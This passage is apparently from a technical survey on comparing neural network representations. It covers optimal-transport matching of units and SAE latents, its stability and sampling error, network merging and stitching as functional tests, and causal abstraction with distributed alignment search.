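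Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the chained plan equals the direct one in one special case, where the latents of one SAE never fire together, a second SAE splits them, and a third splits the pieces again. With a small ε, the two plans differ by at most an amount proportional to ε.

### Uniqueness

Entropic regularisation guarantees a single optimal plan. The penalty is strictly convex, so if two different plans were both optimal, their average would have a lower objective value than either. Suvorikova and colleagues show that every entry of the plan changes smoothly with the costs and masses, which makes their confidence intervals possible.

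Without regularisation, more than one plan can be optimal. For layers of equal size, Khosla and Williams treat such ties as "degenerate cases", but some are easy to produce in practice. For example, if two ReLU units in the same layer stay at zero on every probe input, their tuning curves are identical, so swapping their matches doesn't change the total squared distance.

Regularisation doesn't guarantee a unique optimal plan for the Gromov–Wasserstein problem, because the problem is non-convex. For the two equilateral triangles discussed earlier, a small ε still leaves several optimal plans, each a slightly blurred version of one of the six perfect pairings.

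### How far small errors can move the plan

The minimum cost is stable. If no entry of the cost matrix is wrong by more than δ, the minimum cost is wrong by at most δ, because the plan moves a total mass of 1. Cao and colleagues prove a similar result for errors in the distributions. Suppose that moving a point by some distance changes its cost to any other point by at most L times that distance. Replacing the distributions μ and ν with μ′ and ν′ then changes the transport cost by at most

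L × W(μ, μ′) + L × W(ν, ν′),

where W is the 1-Wasserstein distance. For Euclidean distance L is 1, so if a new text sample shifts each feature's distribution by 0.01, the distance between the features changes by at most 0.02. Squared distance has no fixed L over an unlimited space. Among points no more than R apart, L = 2R works.

A small error in the costs can change the optimal plan abruptly. Suppose two layers have two units each, and the two possible pairings have average costs of 1.00 and 1.01. If an error raises the first to 1.02, the minimum cost rises by only 0.01, but the second pairing becomes optimal and every unit is matched to a different one.

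Regularisation limits such jumps. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that, for fixed masses, a cost error of at most δ changes the mass on any chosen set of entries by at most δ/ε. In their two-latent example, sensitivity grows as ε shrinks. All costs start equal, so each of the two pairings holds half the mass. The table shows the effect of raising the costs in the second pairing by 0.02.

| ε | Mass on the first pairing afterwards | Largest change the theorem allows |
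|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 20 percentage points |
| 0.01 | 88% | No useful limit |
| 0.001 | 100% | No useful limit |

A large ε blurs the plan and a small one makes it sensitive to errors. Suvorikova and colleagues calculate the best compromise for latents that form K matching groups in the two SAEs. Matching groups must hold equal mass, and every cost between non-matching groups must exceed every cost between matching groups by at least γ. The mass sent to the wrong group is then at most

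ε log(K + 1)/γ + δ/ε.

This limit is lowest at ε = √(δγ/log(K + 1)). With ten groups, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the best ε is about 0.014, and at most 14% of the mass goes to the wrong group. With δ = 0.01 the limit is 44%, too weak to be much use. The limit is a worst case, and the actual share may be much smaller.

### When the nearest match survives estimation error

Feature matching often requires only each feature's nearest match, not the whole transport plan. Let Δ be the gap between a feature's true distances to its nearest and second-nearest candidates. Cao and colleagues show that if the estimated distance to every candidate is within η of the true distance, and Δ > 2η, the estimated nearest match is correct.

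Suppose the true distances to two candidates are 0.30 and 0.36. If each estimate is off by at most 0.02, the estimates can come no closer than 0.32 and 0.34, so the nearer candidate still has the smaller estimate. With an error of 0.04, the estimates could be 0.34 and 0.32, and the wrong candidate would be chosen. Researchers see only the estimates, so a guarantee based on them is more useful. If the smallest estimate is more than 2η below the next smallest, where η is the maximum error in each estimate, then the candidate with the smallest estimate is the true nearest match.

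The error bound must hold for all candidates at once, and a dictionary may contain thousands. The theorem also assumes a search over all of them, whereas the method computes transport distances only for the 25 features with the closest centres of mass. With Euclidean costs, the distance between two centres never exceeds the transport distance, which gives a simple check on this shortcut. If the smallest transport distance found is below the distance to the 26th-closest centre, no excluded feature can be closer.

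For supernodes, Cao and colleagues prove that a feature joins the right group if the distance between its estimated and true distributions is within half the corresponding gap. The theorem assumes that each group already has a fixed centre, but their clustering procedure uses distances between pairs of features, so the theorem does not directly cover the groups that the procedure finds.

In both theorems, the "true" match is the one that unlimited data would give under the chosen transport distance. Cao and colleagues also define an unknown "oracle" distance that measures real semantic difference, but the theorems do not bound the gap between the two distances.

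### How many samples transport needs

The size of η depends on the sample size. When n random points approximate a distribution in d dimensions, *A contribution to Optimal Transport on incomparable spaces* (2020) gives an expected Wasserstein error of order n^(−1/d). The error falls slowly in many dimensions because transport has to move mass to the sample points, and even the nearest one is usually far away. For the squared distance between two different distributions, *A Dimension-free Computational Upper-bound for Smooth Optimal Transport Estimation* (2021) cites a better rate of n^(−2/d).

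Entropic transport largely avoids this problem. *Statistical bounds for entropic optimal transport* (2019) credits earlier work with showing that the estimation error shrinks like 1/√n in any dimension, provided the data lie in a bounded region. However, the estimate converges to the regularised cost, which differs from the unregularised cost. Making ε smaller reduces that bias but weakens the guarantee for a given sample size.

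The next table shows how many times more data each rate requires to halve the error.

| Rate | 10 dimensions | 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√n (entropic, ε fixed) | 4 | 4 |
| n^(−2/d) | 32 | About 34 million |
| n^(−1/d) | 1,024 | About 10¹⁵ |

These figures may be too pessimistic for real activations. Peyré states the rate for plain transport in terms of the data's geometric dimension, which can be much lower than the number of coordinates if the data lie near a low-dimensional surface. Plain transport can also avoid the problem when one of the two distributions has finitely many points, a case that *Finite-sample bounds for regularized optimal transport* (2026) analyses.

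*Gromov-Wasserstein Distances* (2022) studies sample complexity for transport between spaces without shared coordinates. Any rate for estimating the true minimum from samples excludes the error from a solver that stops at a local optimum. That error can be large, as the matching of CIFAR-10 classes showed.

The relevant convergence rate depends on what the researcher has sampled. In soft matching, the points are units, and a layer's units are usually all present. Only the inputs are sampled, so each correlation used to compute the costs has an error of roughly 1/√M for M inputs. The slower rates matter if the units themselves are a sample, such as a few hundred neurons recorded from a brain.

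Sampling error is most worrying for the feature distributions of Cao and colleagues, which place 500 tokens in a space with hundreds of dimensions or more. The centre of mass of a random sample converges at a rate of 1/√n in any dimension, which may partly explain why centres matched features about as well as full transport did. But sampling error probably inflates the distances to all candidates by similar amounts, so their ranking may be more reliable than the distances themselves.

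### Confidence intervals for a plan

Suvorikova and colleagues avoid the high-dimensional rates because they compare two fixed, finite dictionaries. For each document, they compute the energy of every latent and the average product of activations for every pair. Averaging these over N documents gives the masses and costs. The regularised plan depends smoothly on the masses and costs, so for large N its errors are approximately normal and shrink like 1/√N. A 95% interval for the fraction of one latent's mass that goes to another is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 σ/√N, where σ measures how strongly individual documents influence the fraction.

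The theorem requires independent documents from a single distribution, finite variances and positive energy for every latent. The trained SAEs, the dictionary sizes and ε must stay fixed as N grows. The researcher must also choose which fractions to report before seeing the evaluation data, or choose them on separate data. The intervals apply to activation costs and to fixed decoder costs, but not to causal costs.

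They also use a bootstrap, which has four steps:

1. Draw N documents from the sample at random, with replacement, and use the same draw for every pair of SAEs.
2. Recompute the energies, costs and plans.
3. Repeat many times, each time recording the largest deviation from the original estimates, relative to each estimate's standard error.
4. Use the 95th percentile of those deviations to set the width of all the intervals together.

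Resampling whole documents preserves the dependence between tokens in the same document.

To test the bootstrap intervals, the researchers drew repeated samples from an artificial distribution with known plans. They recorded how often all four intervals, three for fractions and one for a cost, contained the true values.

| Setting | 64 documents | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, ε = 0.20 | 94.5% | 94.5% | 95.5% | Not tested |
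| Smaller ε, 0.04 | 90.5% | 92.0% | 96.0% | Not tested |
| Rare but influential documents | 27.5% | 72.0% | 92.5% | 93.5% |

In the last setting, one influential type of document had a probability of 0.005. Of the 200 samples of 64 documents each, 145 contained no document of this type, and all 145 sets of intervals failed. Resampling cannot reveal the influence of a document type that is absent from the sample. Since many SAE latents respond to rare topics, this failure could easily occur in practice.

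Suvorikova and colleagues also derive a bound on the plan's error that holds at finite sample sizes. In these tests it was never tighter than the trivial bound that holds for any two plans, so useful intervals depend on the large-sample approximation.

The intervals also do not cover the randomness of training. For five particular SAEs, the difference in average cost between family and animal stories was 0.026, with a document-based interval of 0.023 to 0.030. An interval based on variation between the five training runs was about three times as wide, from 0.016 to 0.037. The wider interval is needed for claims about SAEs trained this way in general.

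### Matches that arise by chance

Choosing the best of many candidates inflates match scores. The correlation between two unrelated units over n independent inputs has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The largest of 1,000 independent standard normal values averages about 3.24, so the best of 1,000 unrelated units correlates with a given unit at about 3.24/√n. This is about 0.10 over 1,000 inputs and 0.3 over 100 inputs. The table gives approximate values for other sizes.

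| Unrelated candidates | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Soft matching gives somewhat lower chance scores than these, since units can't all be matched to their best partners. Real activations can give higher chance scores, because a few extreme activations can dominate a correlation and because neighbouring tokens are not independent, so 10,000 tokens from a few documents may be equivalent to far fewer than 10,000 independent inputs.

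Shuffling the order of the inputs in one network and solving the matching problem again gives a baseline for this effect. Alternatively, one can choose partners on some inputs and measure their correlations on others, which brings the expected score of unrelated units back to zero. Khosla and Williams use random rotations as a different baseline. The rotations preserve everything the two layers share except the alignment of their axes, so they show how much of a score comes from individual units.

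Cosine similarity between SAE latents has another source of chance agreement, which more data doesn't remove. Activations are never negative, and Suvorikova and colleagues compute their similarity without subtracting the mean activations. If two independent latents each fire on a quarter of tokens, always at the same strength, their similarity is 0.25. The 64-latent SAEs have this firing rate on average, because they keep 16 latents active per token. With one-to-one matching, partners in these SAEs had an average similarity of 0.57, but their average Pearson correlation, which subtracts the means, was only about 0.48.

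### The premise no theorem supplies

All of these results take the cost as given. Suppose a researcher sets the cost between two units to the difference in their average activation. The solver still finds the plan with the lowest total cost, that total still obeys the triangle inequality, and regularisation still makes the plan unique and stable. With enough documents, the confidence intervals would also be narrow. Yet the plan could pair a unit that detects cats with one that detects commas, because their average activations are the same. Tuning curves and activation contexts are much better grounds for a match, but only experiments on networks can test the assumption that units with a low cost between them compute the same thing.

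## Whether matched networks compute the same function

Researchers often take a good match between two layers as a sign that the networks compute the same thing. A short calculation shows what else that conclusion requires. Take two networks with n hidden units each, numbered so that matched units share a number. Unit i has tuning curve xᵢ and outgoing weight aᵢ in the first network, and yᵢ and bᵢ in the second. If each network outputs the weighted sum of its units, the outputs differ by

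Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ − Σᵢ bᵢyᵢ = Σᵢ aᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ) + Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)yᵢ.

The first sum on the right has length at most √n ‖a‖ d, where d is the soft matching distance, so a good match makes it small. The second sum depends on whether the two networks use matched units in the same way, which soft matching does not measure. The conclusion also requires the match to hold beyond the probe inputs.

### Same units, different outputs

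Suppose two networks each have two hidden units, one representing a person's height and the other their income. The first network's readout weights are (1, 0) and the second's are (0, 1), so the first outputs height and the second outputs income. The soft matching distance between their hidden layers is still zero, because the layers are identical on every input. A distance of zero shows only that either network could produce the other's output with a different readout. To show that a network uses a unit, one has to change the unit's activation and observe the output.

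Two networks can also have a near-perfect matching score and still compute different functions. Suppose two layers have 100 units each, and 99 pairs match perfectly. The units in the last pair are uncorrelated, and each network reads its output only from its unit in that pair. The soft matching score is 0.99, but the outputs are uncorrelated. Soft matching gives every unit the same mass, so a feature that occupies many units dominates the score even if the output barely depends on it.

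The choice of probe inputs matters just as much. If every digit in a set of images has its own background colour, and every 0 is on red, then a unit that detects red and a unit that detects the digit 0 have a correlation of 1 on these images. On images that pair ten digits and ten colours at random, the two units have a correlation of 0.

### Same outputs, different units

Two networks can also compute the same function with units that don't match. In the earlier example, a layer with two uncorrelated units p and q has a soft matching score of only 0.71 (a distance of 0.77) against a copy of itself rotated by 45 degrees. If the layer is linear and the original network outputs p + q, the rotated network gives the same output on every input with the readout (√2, 0), because its first unit is (p + q)/√2. The readout can undo any other invertible mixing of a linear layer's units in the same way.

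A rotation and its inverse no longer cancel when there is a ReLU between them. ReLUs leave the inputs (1, 0) unchanged. Rotating the inputs first gives (0.71, −0.71), the ReLUs turn this into (0.71, 0), and rotating back gives (0.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0). Several other changes can still be undone after a ReLU, and some of them also lower the soft matching score.

| Change to a hidden layer | Same outputs with a ReLU? | Soft matching score against the original |
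|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | Yes | 1 |
| Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights | Yes | 1 |
| Splitting one of two uncorrelated units into two copies that share its outgoing weights | Yes | 0.83 |
| Adding as many unrelated units as there were before, with outgoing weights of zero | Yes | 0.5 |
| Changing the first layer's weights along input directions absent from the data | Yes, on that data | 1, on that data |
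| Rotating the layer | Generally no | Generally below 1 |

A transformer's weights can be changed in more ways without affecting its output. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, sort a transformer's components by which of these changes each one allows. The units in a feed-forward layer with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, can be reordered but not rescaled. The residual stream can be rotated in any way, because the only nonlinear step along it is a normalisation. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the activation vector by its overall size, which a rotation doesn't change. Two transformers with identical outputs can therefore have residual streams whose units match poorly.

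Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study the extent of this freedom in networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. They derive formulas for every set of weights that achieves the lowest possible error on a given task, and these weights can produce almost any hidden representation. In one example, the network learns where items belong in a hierarchy, and the researchers choose weights that arrange the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant.

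A similar experiment used a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units, trained to recognise the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. An optimiser moved the hidden activations of 1,024 training images until they formed a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted label of every training image the same. These examples show that such networks can exist, but ordinary training may never produce them. Researchers can test how similar trained networks are in practice by merging them.

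### Merging as a test of the match

Researchers merge two networks by reordering the units of one to match the other and averaging the two sets of weights. They then measure the merged network's accuracy. Reordering does not change what a network computes, so any loss of accuracy comes from the averaging. The average includes the outgoing weights, so merging also tests how the networks use their units. The networks with readouts (1, 0) and (0, 1) would fail this test, because their merged readout is (½, ½), which gives neither height nor income.

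Averaging the weights of two identical networks whose units are in different orders can produce a network that computes a different function. For example, a network that computes σ(w₁·x) − σ(w₂·x) still computes the same function after its two hidden units are swapped. If the original and swapped networks are averaged without matching, both units have incoming weights (w₁ + w₂)/2 and an outgoing weight of zero, so the output is zero for every input.

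Singh and Jaggi (2019), in *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport*, match the units by transport. Their method works upwards through the network, one layer at a time:

1. Use the plan from the layer below to rewrite the first network's incoming weights in terms of the second network's units.
2. Solve a transport problem between the two layers' units, with equal masses. The cost is the Euclidean distance between the units' activations before the nonlinearity, or between their incoming weights.
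3. Blend the first network's units according to the plan, so that each blended unit corresponds to one unit in the second network.
4. Average the blended weights with the second network's weights.

They tested it on pairs of image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. Chance accuracy is 10%.

| | VGG11 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| The two original networks | 90.31%, 90.50% | 93.11%, 93.20% |
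| Plain average of the weights | 17.02% | 18.49% |
| Transport, then average | 85.98% | 77.00% |
| Plain average, then retraining | 90.39% | 93.49% |
| Transport, average, then retraining | 90.73% | 93.78% |
| Both networks kept, predictions averaged | 91.34% | 93.89% |

Before retraining, transport recovers most of the lost accuracy for VGG11, so the matched units must have similar roles in the two networks. Accuracy after retraining is a poor test of the match between two networks, because a plain average recovers almost as well. With four VGG11 networks, the difference persists after retraining. Retraining raised accuracy from 10.00% to only 12.40% for plain averaging, and from 73.31% to 90.91% for transport.

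Two networks can be merged successfully even if they compute different functions. Singh and Jaggi trained one network on MNIST without any images of the digit 4, and a second on the 4s and a tenth of the other images. The two scored 87.35% and 89.78% on the full test set, and the best merged network scored 93.11% without retraining. The merged network combined abilities that the originals did not share. Even networks with equal accuracy can compute different functions, since two classifiers that are each 90% accurate may disagree on up to a fifth of inputs.

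A failed merge is also ambiguous, because the merging method itself can add loss. Singh and Jaggi attribute part of the remaining loss to their layer-by-layer search, which may miss the best overall matching. Averaging also shrinks activations. If two units have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, their average has only (1 + ρ)/2 of that variance, or 75% when ρ is 0.5. The survey *Deep Model Merging* (2024) describes a method that corrects for this by rescaling the activations and that reduced the loss barrier between models by 60–100%. The same shrinkage occurs when the rotated linear network is merged with the original using the best unit match. The merged network outputs 0.85(p + q), which is wrong only in scale.

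### Paths between networks

The loss barrier between two networks is the largest amount by which the loss along the straight line between their weights exceeds the corresponding weighted average of the losses at the two ends. In *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020) looked for curved paths instead. They paired units one to one by the correlation of their activations, reordered one network to match, and trained a curve between the two so that every network along it would have a low loss. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-100.

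| Architecture | The original networks, on average | Lowest on the curve, unmatched | Lowest on the curve, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyTen (0.09 million parameters) | 58.1% | 53.2% | 57.7% |
| ResNet32 (0.47 million) | 67.1% | 64.7% | 66.6% |
| GoogLeNet (10.24 million) | 73.2% | 69.8% | 72.9% |

Matching nearly removes the dip along the curve. But this is a weaker test than merging, because the middle of the curve is trained, and even unmatched curves lose only a few points. The units at the midpoint of an unmatched curve were also mostly aligned with those of the original networks, so training had already done some of the matching.

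Tatro and colleagues prove that matching lowers, or at least does not raise, an upper bound on the loss along the curve. Lowering the bound doesn't guarantee a lower loss. The theorem also applies to matching by squared distances between activations before the nonlinearity, but matching by correlations after the nonlinearity worked better in the experiments.

### Merging transformers

For transformers, reordering units often leaves a loss barrier. Theus and colleagues fit a rotation for the residual stream, reorder the units in each feed-forward layer, and match the attention heads. They report the first straight paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained vision transformers and between independently trained GPT-2 models. One version of the method trains the alignment to minimise the loss of the interpolated network. As long as the alignment uses only exact symmetries,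 this training cannot change what either original network computes. The low barriers are strong evidence that separately trained transformers can be close to reparametrised copies of each other. But the method rotates the residual stream, so they don't show that individual residual-stream units correspond. Theus and colleagues also found that soft matchings, which entropic transport can provide, sometimes improved the merged models, although soft matchings don't preserve each network's function exactly.

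Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transport and Merge*, use transport to merge language models with different architectures. They aim to move knowledge from a large model into a smaller one for languages with little training data, such as Malaysian languages and Cantonese. As in the multi-level method described earlier, they match units by correlation distance and then match layers by the resulting transport costs. They use the transport plans to convert the large model's weight matrices to the small model's size. They then replace part of the small model's weights, but only for the units most active on the chosen text. As an optional last step, they freeze the imported weights and train the rest.

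Cui and colleagues report consistent improvements over the original small models. These gains are useful in practice, but they are weaker evidence of a correspondence than a successful full merge would be, because most of the small model stays intact and would keep working after a poor match. Shuffling the transport plan before importing the weights would show how much of the gain depends on which units the method pairs. *Model Merging* (2026) calls merging large models with different architectures "largely unsolved", partly because the models' learned representations must agree in meaning.

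### Stitching networks together

Model stitching is another functional test. Researchers take the early layers of one network and the late layers of another, freeze both, and train a linear map between them. If the combined network performs as well as the one that supplied the late layers, they call the two networks compatible at the layer where they were joined. Many researchers have taken this to mean that the networks capture similar information.

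In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested this with digits on coloured backgrounds. They trained one network to recognise digits while the colours varied at random, and another to recognise colours in images without digits. They then stitched the colour network's early layers to the digit network's late layers, using images in which each digit had its own colour. The stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

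Information about digits might have leaked through the colour network, so the digits were also removed from the stitching images. The linear map then had to send each plain colour to one class of a network trained on greyscale digits. It reached 100% accuracy at every layer, while the digit network scored 99.0% on real digits.

They repeated this with larger networks. Stylized ImageNet changes the textures in ImageNet photographs, which forces a network to rely on shape. The random clusters are artificial activation vectors scattered around one random centre per class.

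| Early layers | Late layers | Stitched before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before the classifier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Stylized ImageNet | 58.39% | 61.53% | 74.34% | 60.18% |
| Stylized ImageNet | ImageNet | 10.61% | 17.60% | 49.17% | 76.13% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Birdsong | 15.40% | 25.00% | 88.40% | 77.98% |
| Random clusters | ImageNet | 4.77% | 96.59% | 100% | 76.13% |

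The baselines for the birdsong and ImageNet networks are their accuracies on their own tasks, which are only a rough standard for a different set of inputs. The random clusters are the most informative case because they contain no information about photographs. Smith and colleagues think stitching works mainly because the representations form well-separated clusters. Linear algebra supports this, since if the ten cluster centres are linearly independent, some matrix maps each of them to any chosen target, including the region that the late layers label "cat". Smith and colleagues also stitched a network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8, and found compatibility in the later layers.

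A transport plan is far more constrained than a trained linear map. Soft matching uses no labels, and it would match a network to itself unit by unit, without shifting the classes. But it is just as vulnerable as a trained map to correlated cues. If colour and digit always occur together in the probe images, a network that classifies by colour and one that classifies by digit may both have late units that respond to the same images, and these units will match well.

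Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, address this problem by training the linear map on synthetic images. They make one for each training image by adjusting random noise until the early layers represent it almost exactly as they represent the training image. They use the second network's own response to each synthetic image as the target, then test the map on ordinary images. If the two networks rely on different cues, the second network responds to a synthetic image quite differently than to the original, and the map learns the wrong correspondence.

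Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched several ResNet-18 networks into one trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how well the stitched networks' predictions agreed with that network's own. One of the networks had learned to classify images by a coloured pixel that revealed the class. Standard stitching gave high agreement in the deep layers even for this network, but with the synthetic images agreement quickly fell to chance. Networks that differed only in their random initialisation agreed much better. The new method also showed larger differences between ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial images than earlier stitching work had. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no independent measure of functional similarity exists to check these results against, and that they tested only image classifiers.

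### When similarity is evidence about function

A high similarity score is evidence of a shared function only if such scores are less common between networks with different functions. Braun and colleagues tested this in linear networks. They moved at random through the weights that solve a task and measured how well one hidden layer predicts another by linear regression. On average, predictions were only slightly better between networks with the same function than between networks with different functions. The predictions depended more on whether the weights had extra freedom, such as the freedom to represent input directions that the task doesn't need.

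Similarity becomes much more informative if the network has to tolerate noise in its weights. Noise in the readout weights does more harm when hidden activations are large, and noise in the first layer does more harm when the readout weights are large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss rises with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X holds the inputs, W₁ the first layer's weights and W₂ the readout. A network with one input of size 1 and one hidden unit can compute the identity with weights 10 and 0.1, which makes this sum 100.01, or with weights 1 and 1, which makes it 2.

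The solutions that minimise the sum all have the same inner products between the hidden activations of different inputs, and these depend only on the training data. Their formula also gives a converse, because squaring the matrix of hidden inner products gives the matrix of inner products between the outputs. Two such networks with the same hidden inner products therefore have the same outputs on the training data, up to a rotation or reflection. The networks with readouts (1, 0) and (0, 1) don't minimise the sum, because each has an unused hidden unit and removing it would lower the sum.

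Neither tolerance to input noise nor good performance on new data has this effect, because both are possible with almost arbitrary hidden representations.

The result is less helpful for unit matching. The hidden layers of these linear networks are unique only up to a rotation, so their units may match poorly even though their inner products agree. A ReLU removes much of that freedom. Braun and colleagues also found that adding useless or duplicate units to a trained ReLU network made it more sensitive to weight noise. Training that favours small weights may therefore discourage these additions, which would make a poor match stronger evidence that two networks differ. But if two classifiers have identical hidden layers and one swaps the labels for 7 and 8, the hidden layers match perfectly under any measure, and only comparing the readouts or outputs reveals the difference.

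## What it means to locate a variable in a network

A matching score measures how activations vary together, but not whether a network uses the units that match. Causal abstraction tests this by intervening on the network. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour, then looks for a place in the network that plays the role of each variable in the algorithm. A place plays that role if changing it affects the network's output the same way that changing the variable affects the algorithm's output.

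The algorithm takes the form of a causal model, in which a fixed rule computes each variable from other variables or from the input. Its abstract variables are the ones between the input and the output. A standard example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is four objects a, b, c and d, and the output is 1 if the pairs (a, b) and (c, d) are both equal or both unequal, and 0 otherwise. The obvious causal model has two abstract variables:

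- E₁ = 1 if a = b, otherwise 0
- E₂ = 1 if c = d, otherwise 0
- output = 1 if E₁ = E₂, otherwise 0

An interchange intervention runs a model on a base input with one internal value replaced by its value on a source input. For example, the base might be (1, 1, 2, 2) and the source (1, 2, 3, 3). In the source, E₁ is 0 and E₂ is 1.

| Intervention on the base | E₁ | E₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
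| Replace E₁ with its source value | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Replace E₂ with its source value | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The same operation can be applied to a network that has learned the task. The researcher picks a neural site, which can be a unit, a block of coordinates, a subspace or a whole layer. They record the site's activation on the source, run the network on the base, overwrite the site with the recorded activation, and let the later layers compute the answer. For this pair, overwriting a site that realises E₁ must change the network's answer from 1 to 0, and overwriting a site that realises E₂ must leave it at 1.

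Testing one pair of base and source inputs is not enough to locate a variable. Swapping an entire layer also changes the answer to 0 here, because 0 is the source's own answer. With the source (1, 2, 3, 4), replacing E₁ in the causal model still gives 0, but swapping the whole layer gives 1. A site realises a variable only if the network and the causal model agree for every base and source.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this test with probing, which trains a small model to predict a property from a network's activations. Suppose one unit holds an exact copy of E₁ but its outgoing weights are all zero. A probe would read E₁ from it perfectly, but swapping its activation would never change the output.

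### Why the choice of pairs matters

Networks trained on difficult tasks rarely give the same output as a causal model on every pair of base and source inputs, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the two outputs are the same after matching interventions. The intervention on the network follows a handle, which specifies which sites to change and how strongly.

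For a given variable, some pairs change its value and others leave it fixed. In hierarchical equality, changing E₁ alone always flips the output, so a handle that does nothing fails on every pair that changes E₁ and succeeds on all the others. If the four objects are numbers drawn at random from 1 to 100, any given two are equal 1% of the time, so E₁ changes in about 2% of pairs (2 × 0.01 × 0.99). The handle that does nothing would therefore have an IIA of about 98%.

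Chang and colleagues avoid this by scoring the two kinds of pair separately and weighting them equally, which lowers the useless handle's score to 50%. Balancing the outputs is not a substitute, since a set of pairs that never changes the variable can still have half its answers 1 and half 0. The pairs also need to vary E₂, because a handle for E₁ that swaps a whole layer gives the right answer whenever the base and source agree on E₂, which happens in 98% of random pairs.

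### Distributed alignment search

A variable may have no unit of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its hidden layer rotates the input by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. This is correct for all four inputs. The causal model copies x₁ into a variable V₁ and x₂ into V₂, and outputs "V₁ and V₂".

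With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), replacing V₁ makes the causal model output true. Replacing h₁ in the network gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs false. Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees recovers the coordinates x₁ and x₂. If the researcher replaces x₁ with its source value and rotates forward again, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs true.

Swapping the rotated coordinate gives the correct output for all 16 pairs, swapping h₁ does so for 15, and doing nothing does so for 12. Doing nothing scores so well because the answer is false whenever x₂ is 0, whatever the value of V₁. Only four pairs require the output to change. Swapping h₁ gives the correct output for three of them, and doing nothing for none.

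Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation by gradient descent:

1. Freeze the network, and choose a layer and a number of dimensions k for the variable.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and multiply both of the layer's activation vectors by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates them.
3. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Rotate back with the inverse of R and run the remaining layers.
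5. Compute the loss, which is low if the network gives a high probability to the causal model's answer after the same swap.
6. Adjust R to lower the loss, and repeat with other pairs.

To align two variables at once, the method gives each its own block of rotated coordinates.

Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to networks with three layers of 16 or 32 units that had learned hierarchical equality perfectly. They tested three causal models that each solve the task. One computes both equality variables, one computes only E₁ before the final step, and one just stores the first object. The table gives the best IIA across several network and subspace sizes.

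| Abstract variables | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Best group of adjacent units, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E₁ and E₂ | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| E₁ only | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

All three causal models give the same answers, so the networks' ordinary answers could not have distinguished them. The interventions favour the models with equality variables, but only after a rotation. By the third layer the network probably holds little beyond its answer. If so, a swap there can only keep the base's answer or bring in the source's, and each is right about half the time on balanced pairs. The scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the pairs used to train R. Chang and colleagues later measured DAS on separate test pairs for this task and found an IIA of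 99.4% on pairs that change a variable and over 99.9% on the others.

A site can also pass the test for a variable without storing it as a single value. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs by one word. They found a subspace with an IIA of 100% for whether the first of the differing words entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". With a second rotation inside that subspace, they found a part that represented the identity of one word, with an IIA of up to 98%. They concluded that the site stores the two words. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the first test could not distinguish a site that stores the words from one that stores only the relation. The same check on the E₁ subspace found no trace of the first object's identity, with an IIA of 51%.

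Gradient descent finds the rotation, but researchers must choose the layer and the number of dimensions, and each combination needs its own training run. Searching for two variables across three layers and 1 to 16 dimensions requires 96 runs, which took Chang and colleagues 184 seconds on average. They also searched Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers with 2,304 coordinates each, for two variables involved in answering multiple-choice questions. The full DAS search took about 510 minutes, even though it covered only the last token of each prompt. They use transport to narrow this search, as the next section explains.

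There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 units from a layer of 32. Geiger and colleagues estimate that testing them all would take 6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 19 years, whereas DAS took 502 seconds on the same layer.

### From accuracy to abstraction

High IIA is a weaker condition than exact transformation or constructive abstraction, two formal relations between a network and a causal model. An exact transformation needs a map τ from the network's states to the causal model's states, and a rule that pairs each permitted intervention on the network with one on the causal model. Intervening on the network and then applying τ must always give the same result as applying τ first and then making the paired intervention. A constructive abstraction also requires τ to compute each variable in the causal model only from its own group of network variables, and the groups can't overlap. The groups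 can be blocks of rotated coordinates.

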